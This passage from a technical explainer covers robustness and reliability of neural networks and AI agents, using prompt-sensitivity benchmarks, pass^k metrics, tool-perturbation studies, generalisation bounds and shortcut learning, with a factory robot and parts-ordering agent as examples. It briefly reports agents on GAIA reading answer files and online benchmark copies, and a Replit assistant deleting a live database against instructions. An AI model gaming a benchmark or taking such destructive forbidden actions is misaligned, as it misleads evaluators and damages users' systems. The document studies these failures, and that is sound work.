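A proof can't correct a faulty specification either. The model that detects yellow vests could pass verification on every test picture and still miss a visitor without a vest. If somebody labelled a picture of a half-hidden worker "no person", a certificate for that label guarantees that the arm keeps moving. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists specifying the task as a challenge separate from robustness and verification.

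The property may also cover too little of the system. VNN-COMP tests what a network computes from one input. Sasaki and colleagues describe a complementary contest, ARCH-COMP, for systems in which a network's output affects its next input. For example, when an aircraft turns, its angle to another aircraft changes, and that new angle becomes part of the next input. Even if each turn is correct on its own, a series of turns could still bring the two aircraft together.

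## How stable are language models and agents under small changes?

AI agents work in the same kind of loop as a network that advises an aircraft. An agent is a program built around a language model, which is trained to continue a text. The continuation can be a command to a tool, such as a database or a web browser, and the tool's response becomes part of the model's next input.

Suppose the factory uses an agent to order spare parts. A mechanic types "We need 2 drive belts by Friday", and the agent searches the stock list, compares suppliers and places an order. A slightly different request, or a slightly different response from a supplier's website, could lead to a different order.

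### What is a small change to a text?

Counting the characters that change is a poor way to measure how much the meaning changes:

| Original | Changed version | Characters changed | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 belts | Order 12 belts | 1 | No |
| Do not use express delivery | Do use express delivery | 4 | No |
| We need 2 drive belts by Friday | Please get us a pair of drive belts, Friday at the latest | Most of them | Yes |

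An agent that gave the same output whenever up to four characters of a request changed would order the same number of belts whether a mechanic asked for 2 or 12. Testers therefore use a set of permitted rewrites instead of a limit on the number of changed characters, and they have to check that each rewrite keeps the meaning.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) allows rewrites that leave the expected answer unchanged and remove nothing needed to find it. The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typing errors, split or merged words and extra spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the text. Augmentation adds material such as an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing rewords the question. A language model checked samples of every type, and human experts also checked the riskiest ones. Of the checked rewrites, 99.8% kept all the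 crucial information.

An agent also receives input from sources other than the user. A supplier might rename a field from `delivery_date` to `deliveryDate`, or its server might respond too slowly. Agents can reach the right result in different ways, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares the final state of the system rather than the wording of the answer. The agent passes if it puts the right order in the database for both versions of the request.

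### Formats, typing errors and rewording

Early studies found that language models were sensitive to details most people would ignore. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of the prompt (the text a model receives), such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measured how much the scores varied. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study it describes, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.

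Romanou and colleagues tested whether newer and larger models are still sensitive to small changes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses under the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
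| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding badly affects the small Llama model but hardly affects the two commercial models. Typing and spacing errors reduce GPT-5's performance about as much as Llama's. GPT-5 might do better with its full reasoning, which the test didn't use. The losses from paraphrasing are low, but they may be underestimates, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into more standard language.

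A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model fails on hard questions or on awkward wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings for which the model answers question $i$ correctly, then

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of } p_i \text{ across questions} + \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

The second term measures how often a model's answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and gets the other half right in six wordings out of ten. Its accuracy is 80% and the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The second term is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, so wording accounts for three quarters of the variance. In the actual tests, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. This is an upper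 limit on the effect of wording, because the tests ran each wording only once and some answers might have changed on a second run with the same wording.

The effect of rewording also depends on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reworded 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in four models. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how unusual it is. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. The highest score came from a prompt that mentions "a planet other than Earth", which may have encouraged the model to avoid Earth-like animals. Each rewording had only ten responses, so chance probably explains some of the spread too.

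### Different outputs for identical inputs

An agent can also give different results when nobody changes the input. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours the token with the highest score. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the first has a probability of 52% at $T = 1$ and 73% at $T = 0.1$. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

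Outputs can still vary at a temperature of zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to numerical effects, citing work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab from 2025. Because of rounding, the order of an addition matters. With three significant digits, for example,

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

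A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. This can make the sums slightly different, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores has the higher one.

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything after it. If a token differed from an earlier run once in 10,000 tokens, about 18% of 2,000-token answers would diverge. An agent that searches the web may also find that a page has changed since its last visit.

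### Succeeding every time

A factory that orders belts every week needs an agent that succeeds every time. Testers use pass^k (pass-hat-k) for the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each run and the runs are independent, then

$$0.9^8 = 0.43$$

so it succeeds in all eight runs only 43% of the time. An average success rate of 90% across many tasks can hide a better result than this. If the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, it succeeds eight times running on 90% of the tasks. For a fixed average, 43% is the lowest possible figure when the runs of each task are independent, because $p^8$ is a convex function and any difference between tasks raises its average.

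An agent that fails at the same tasks every time is easier to manage than one whose failures vary between runs. Testers can find the tasks the first agent can't do and assign them to a person, but one successful test of the second is weak evidence that its next run will succeed.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of $k$ runs contain only successes. Estimating pass^8 therefore takes at least eight runs of each task. Four successes in five runs give $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ successful pairs out of $\binom{5}{2} = 10$, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because a success rate measured in a few runs is uncertain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works out how uncertain pass^k estimates are.

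### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, altered interfaces or reworded instructions |
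| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How many tasks involve no broken rule, and how severe the violations are |

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs of a task, the outcome consistency for that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The consistency metric gives a score of 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures only whether the runs agree. Each robustness score is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if accuracy falls from 75% to 63%, the score is 0.84.

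Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it.

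Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, which cover these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

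The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability depends on the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety so that averaging can't hide a rare disaster. Robustness was already high for weak models, with group scores from 0.84 to 0.99, so it could hardly rise. A weak model can also get a high consistency score by failing every time. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, well above the 0.55 of an agent that gets half of its tasks right. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the lowest and highest agents. The overall score therefore shows mainly that newer models estimate their chances of success better, and much less about whether they repeat their successes.

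The cause of the losses in the prompt test is also somewhat uncertain. Its rewritten prompts imitate hurried users, with abbreviations, typing errors and fragments such as "latest census pls". A language model wrote them and was instructed to keep all the information, but the published procedure doesn't mention checking that it did, so some agents may have failed because a detail was missing.

The researchers also discovered that agents could look up the GAIA answers they were supposed to research. The folder they could open contained a file with the correct answer, and they could find copies of the benchmark online. In many cases an agent went straight to one of these copies. Princeton closed these gaps before publishing the final results. It also corrected the original consistency formula, which had given every task with mixed outcomes a score of zero.

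### Consistency in later models

The first results for newer models are mixed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each model the same programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Their success rates per run were similar, at 26.6% and 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for a team that can run several attempts and pick out a correct one, and GPT-6 Astra suits a team that must rely on a single attempt.

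In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents reconstruct electronic circuits from experiments. GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of 18 tasks in both runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnose each of a set of technical faults three times. Luna solved 32% to 36% of the cases, depending on the method, in some runs but not in others. For Sol, this share was only 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was just 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, so most of its advantage came from consistently solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes. Stronger models are therefore not always less consistent. Consistency may depend on how close a model is to solving every task, since a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

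### Faults and altered tools

Rabanser and colleagues report that most models cope well with tool faults, but their test may have been mild. It introduces a fault in 20% of calls and then makes up to three attempts at recovery, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the test ran as the published code describes, the agent receives an error only in

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

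or about 2% of its calls. A high score then partly reflects the retries built into the test.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original instructions to 88.1% (141 of 160) with reworded ones, which also contained irrelevant details and corrections. When Gupta combined the changed instructions with tool faults, about 84% of runs succeeded. GPT-4o had similar results and cost 82 times as much. Gupta ran each task only twice per setting, which is too few to estimate well how often an agent would succeed eight times in a row.

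In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 25 office tasks and 25 tasks with software tools. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting something false. The models lost an average of 21.8% of their normal score on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tool tasks.

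Many of these changes are larger than a rewording. For instance, if a number is missing from the notes, the agent has to ask for it, which tests a different ability. The normal scores also come from only 25 tasks, so they are uncertain by up to about 18 points either way.

Some models lost much more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the original office tasks, at 88.0, but fell to 47.0 after the changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has nearly the same general capability, fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

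A subtle change to a tool can do more damage than an obvious one. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A missing tool produces an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs. If the description says that the quantity field counts belts when it counts boxes of ten, an agent that wants two belts enters 2, and the supplier accepts the order and delivers 20. In 30 runs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed only after a change, Xu and colleagues found that the agent rarely questioned the altered information and often used it without checking.

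### What reduces the variation?

A fixed input format removes some changes before the model receives them. The factory could replace the free-text request with a form that has a menu of parts, a number field and a calendar. A program then writes the prompt from the form, always with the same words and spacing, so typing errors and rewording no longer reach the agent. The form can't handle a request its designers didn't anticipate, and if it has a comment box, typing errors and rewording can reach the agent through it.

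Developers can train a model on several versions of the same input. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses matching multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each question. Consistency training also adds a loss that penalizes the model for giving different outputs for different versions of an input, as AugMix does for images. Training on varied instructions has limits. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction is phrased in a way they haven't encountered.

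Voting reduces random errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If the agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35% by the same calculation. Voting also can't help on cases where every run fails. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Luna failed 26% of the cases in all three runs when it had to answer in a single step. Different models, like separately written programs, may not fail independently. The agents also have to vote before anyone acts on the answer, because otherwise the factory will receive three orders.

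An ordinary program can check an agent's output before it takes effect. For example, it could reject any order for more than ten belts or for a part that isn't in the catalogue. Rabanser and colleagues suggest small checks like this because engineers can verify them even if they can't verify the agent. They also mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A database that blocks deletion commands from the agent prevents this, however the instructions are worded. But the check on belts would still accept an order for the wrong belt if it's in the catalogue and the quantity is ten or fewer.

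Retries work well for brief faults. If each call fails independently 10% of the time, all three of three attempts fail in only 1 of 1,000 cases. In Gupta's tests, 79 of 80 runs succeeded when the only faults were timeouts, but 75 of 80 succeeded when servers rejected calls because the agent had made too many, and some agents gave up instead of trying again. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also wrote a critique of its own failures recovered from 35 of 52, though the difference could be due to chance.

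A retry can also repeat an action that has already worked. If the supplier accepts an order but its confirmation arrives too late, the agent may order the belts again. Engineers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and having the supplier's server ignore duplicates.

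## Does stability under small changes help in situations nobody considered?

Steimers and Schneider argue that complex environments produce situations nobody considered, so an AI system's outputs must stay reliable when its inputs change slightly. Whether this helps in those situations depends on how close they are to the ones the developers tested.

### What a stable model gains from each test

Suppose the stopping software correctly reports a worker in a test picture, and a verifier proves that it still does so when any colour value changes by up to 2 levels. Months later, a film of dust dims the image, new lamps give a slightly yellower light, and a firmware update makes the camera round colours differently. The proof covers these changes even though nobody listed them, provided that together they move no colour value in that scene by more than 2 levels.

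A stability proof covers every input change below a certain size, including changes caused by factors that nobody listed and that combinatorial tests therefore don't cover. Without stability, a right answer on one picture is only weak evidence that the system will be right on even a very similar one.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Before training, divide all possible examples (a picture together with its label) into $K$ cells. A learning algorithm is $(K, \epsilon(s))$-robust if, for every training example in the set $s$, the loss on any other example in the same cell differs by at most $\epsilon(s)$. Here $\epsilon(s)$ is a difference in loss and not the size of a change to a picture. If the algorithm trains on $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

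$$|L - L_n| \;\le\; \epsilon(s) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $L$ is the expected loss on new examples, $L_n$ is the average loss on the training examples and $M$ is the largest possible loss.

If the training examples fell into the cells in exactly the right proportions, $\epsilon(s)$ alone would be enough, because each new example has nearly the same loss as the training examples in its cell. By chance, some cells receive too many training examples and others too few or none. The second term allows for this by assuming the largest possible loss wherever the proportions are wrong.

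Suppose each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so $M = 1$, and there are 2,000 cells. With 100,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.17. The error rate on new pictures is at most the training error plus $\epsilon(s)$ plus 17 percentage points. With a million examples, the second term falls to about 0.05.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of this robustness is both necessary and sufficient for a learning algorithm to generalise. But the theorem is about average loss on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantee no longer applies if the company moves the arm to the open yard.

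Even inside the hall, the bound limits only the average loss, so the model may be wrong every time in a rare situation whose cell has no training examples.

### How much do the tested points cover?

The number of cells can be enormous. Take a model with ten inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, that is stable when every input changes by up to 0.05. One tested point then covers an interval of length 0.1 in each input, and its share of the whole space is

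$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

Covering everything would take ten billion tested points. If the cells also separate two possible labels, $K$ is 20 billion, and the second term in Xu and Mannor's bound stays above 1 until the developers have about 28 billion examples. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless before then. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) gives this as the reason bounds of this kind are generally not tight.

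Real inputs rarely fill the whole space, though. Suppose the ten inputs are temperature sensors on a machine, and all ten readings depend on its speed, its load and the temperature of the room. If a step of 0.05 in any of these three, also scaled from 0 to 1, covers the corresponding readings, the developers need only

$$10^3 = 1{,}000$$

points. This is a good reply to the argument from volume, and it helps explain how models can generalise from a manageable number of examples.

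However, the smaller count assumes that nothing else affects the readings. If a cooling pipe becomes blocked, one sensor heats up while the others stay normal, which no combination of speed, load and room temperature produces. The readings then fall outside the three-dimensional set that the thousand points cover. Unconsidered situations often change the readings in a new direction like this, and the count drops from ten billion to a thousand because it leaves such directions out.

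Pictures add a further difficulty because a small change in the scene can change the pixel values a lot, as with the nudged camera. The scenes in the factory hall may vary in a modest number of ways, such as where the worker stands and how bright the lamps are, but a proof for changes of up to 2 levels may still not cover the same worker one pixel further to the side.

Steimers and Schneider's discussion of safety margins also gives a good reason not to rely on stability alone. Engineers can use an input's distance from a classifier's decision boundary as a measure of reliability, but only where the training data are dense. Where data are sparse or absent, the position of the boundary depends on assumptions made in training, so a large distance is no evidence that the answer is right. The software might therefore report "no person" for the worker behind the grey panel and keep that answer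 under every small change. Steimers and Schneider also expect that even a model that generalises very well will not react appropriately to every state of its environment.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Models that pass the same tests can behave differently in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. The procedure provides no basis for choosing among these models, so arbitrary details determine which one the developers get.

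One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of cases grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The early growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$, is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and with $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 1.5% in the second. Each forecast changes only slightly if the latest case count changes slightly, so a test of stability wouldn't show which one to believe.

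To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other pictures. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies. The corruptions are at their highest strength. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

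| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet pictures | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies scored almost the same on standard images. On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 one standard deviation below the average got 17.3% right, and one that was one standard deviation above got 22.1%. Standard and pixelated scores were only weakly related, so developers couldn't have used the standard score to pick the better copy. Scores under different corruptions were also only weakly related, so a copy that handles pixelation well may not handle blur well.

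The random seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and every copy got worse. D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as conservative, since changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit the data equally well. They recommend testing a model directly for each behaviour it needs. One such test could measure stability under blur. It would rule out some bad models, but the remaining ones could still behave differently in situations the tests don't cover.

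Different models can also learn the same wrong rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by location instead of shape.

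Slight noise in a picture doesn't move a star from one corner to another. A model that relies on location can therefore be very stable and score well on a robustness test with noisy pictures. The same is true of models that rely on larger shortcuts, such as the yellow vests in the factory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Blurring the old scans a little would probably have left the token visible.

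Designers can block a shortcut they know about. For example, a convolutional network couldn't have taken the location shortcut in the star experiment, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. The developers of the pneumonia classifier would have had to notice the token before they could stop the classifier from relying on it.

### From artificial changes to new photographs

The most direct way to test whether stability under small changes carries over to new situations is to compare how the same models perform under both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this with 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust. Some tests used artificial changes, such as noise, blur and worst-case perturbations, and others used unmodified photographs from different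 collections. One of these collections, ImageNetV2, was an attempt by other researchers to recreate the original ImageNet test set with new pictures.

More accurate models usually do better on new pictures too, so Taori and colleagues subtracted this effect. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the standard ones. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the infection rate.) A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

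$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard pictures typically score 70% on the new ones, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Robustness to artificial changes predicted very little about a model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for worst-case perturbations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but training a model on brighter or darker pictures didn't make it substantially more robust on the new collections.

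Adversarial training did help when the natural change was also small. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained models scored higher than predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still less accurate on these worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points, because their accuracy started lower, even though it fell less between frames.

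One result on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, goes against the general pattern. A model with adversarial training beat the prediction by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A painting of a dog differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel, so the benefit extended far beyond the range of changes used in training. Adversarial training makes models rely less on fine detail, and a painting often keeps an object's outline while changing its texture, which may explain the gain. If so, the benefit depends on whether the new situation preserves the features the model relies on, and developers can't know this about a situation they haven't thought of.

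Training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several of the natural shifts, and it didn't help every model. On ImageNetV2, the model that improved most was trained on an extra 300 million pictures and lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of 8.6. Another model trained on the same pictures did slightly worse than predicted.

Later work made broad training data look more useful. In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It lost much less accuracy on new collections of pictures than earlier models with the same score on the standard test. In 2022 Fang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the diversity of the training pictures. The 204 models are therefore a poor guide to how well current models handle new photographs, but the finding that different kinds of robustness need separate tests doesn't depend on the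 models' age. In the robot tests of 2025 and 2026, too, models that were stable under new lighting could still fail when the camera moved.

Stability enlarges the neighbourhood around each example, while broad data adds examples in new places, so that fewer situations are far from all of them. Geirhos and colleagues warn that shortcuts remain even in very large data sets. A billion street photographs may include many people in grey overalls, but probably few crouching behind a panel held by a robot arm.

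### When the answer should have changed

An unconsidered situation often requires a different answer from the familiar situation it resembles, and stability can then do harm. Suppose a worker's grey glove in front of a grey panel changes each colour value in the picture by at most 2 levels. If the software's answer for the bare panel is stable under changes of up to 2 levels, the software must give the same answer when the glove is there, so one of the two answers is wrong.

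In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) use the term "excessive invariance" for this kind of failure, in which the output stays the same although the content that matters has changed. They demonstrated it with a network that can also run backwards. The network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, but only 1,000 of them, one for each ImageNet category, determine the answer. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories.

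A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network, so the failure isn't peculiar to reversible ones. A camera would hardly ever record these constructed pictures, but they show how little of a picture's content has to affect the output. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a model to use whatever features predict the label but not to use the rest. The shortcut with the stars and moons fits this explanation.

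Training for stability can make the problem worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had used. For each image, they searched the training set for an image of a different digit that could be shifted or rotated to match it most closely. They then altered the original to look more like the second image, and 40 people labelled the results.

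When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, people relabeled 21% of the altered digits. On those, models trained to be stable agreed with the people less than 5% of the time. When the method instead limited the number of changed pixels, it changed 26 on average, and people relabeled 55% of the digits. The stable models agreed with them on under 58% of these. Models without this training were less vulnerable to such changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends the finding to models whose stability had been proved. These models kept their original answers, as proved, on digits that people now read differently.

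A change of 0.3 is very large, and digits are unusual because a few strokes can turn one into another. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary photographs with different labels usually differ by much more than the changes used in common robustness tests. The conflict is therefore a reason to choose the permitted change carefully, but a weak argument against stability under a change of one or two colour levels. Developers can ask people whether the right answer stays the same at the proposed limit. They can also add pairs of pictures that differ slightly but need different answers, such as a panel with and without a hand on its edge.

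Stability under small changes does not help with concept drift, whichever changes are permitted. For example, when the factory speeds up the arm, the right answer changes while the picture stays the same.

### Reasoning through an unfamiliar situation

All these arguments assume that a model handles a new situation by relying on its resemblance to old ones. A general model might instead investigate the situation and work out what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to this. In it, AI agents have to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

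When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra described the mechanics of each game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. This is strong evidence that a model can cope with conditions its developers never specified individually, and stability under small changes to the screen contributes little to that ability.

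Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

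An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels with the company's own harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the same game. A company that adopts such a model therefore needs to test it with the memory setup it will use, since a change in the surrounding software that seems purely technical can determine whether the model works out the rules.

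Exploration is also much safer in a game than in a factory. A player can find out what an object does by touching it, and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves. A robot arm trying an unfamiliar movement near a person may injure them before it has learned anything. Steimers and Schneider call this the safe exploration problem. They add that it affects software too, because a program that experiments with the settings of an industrial process can be as dangerous as a vehicle exploring a hall, unless engineers disconnect the program from the real process. In a simulation the model can explore safely, but it learns only about hazards that the simulator contains.

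A safety function also has to be right far more often than a game player. By the $3/n$ rule, even 300 games without a failure would show only that the failure rate on games of that kind is below about 1%. The stopping software has a fraction of a second to react to a worker, which leaves a large model little time to form and test a theory about the scene. Success in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence that the same model could safely control the arm.

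It's better evidence for tasks where an agent has time and can undo its mistakes. The agent that orders drive belts could enter a quantity of 2, read the total price and notice that the supplier sells belts in boxes of ten before it confirms the order. But the agent first has to suspect that something is unusual. In the AgentPerturb tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely questioned a false tool description and simply used the tool. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is unfamiliar, so a model always does well to start by exploring, whereas a supplier's order form can look the same as it did last week even though its meaning has changed.

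## What should a system do when it meets an unconsidered situation?

The stopping software in the factory hall, like the agent that orders drive belts, needs a way to recognise a strange situation. Its designers can try to build in that ability, give the software a safe response, and arrange for engineers to hear about the situation afterwards.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A classifier with a fixed list of labels will assign one of them even to a picture full of steam. To catch such cases, developers can have the system compute a score for how unfamiliar the picture is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

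The simplest score is the probability of the most likely label. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), because classifiers tend to be less confident about inputs that they get wrong or that are unlike their training data. However, the probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's raw scores. Suppose the raw scores for "no person" and "person" are 10 and 5 for the empty hall, and 2 and −3 for the steam. The difference is 5 in both cases, so the network gives "no person" the same probability, 99.3%.

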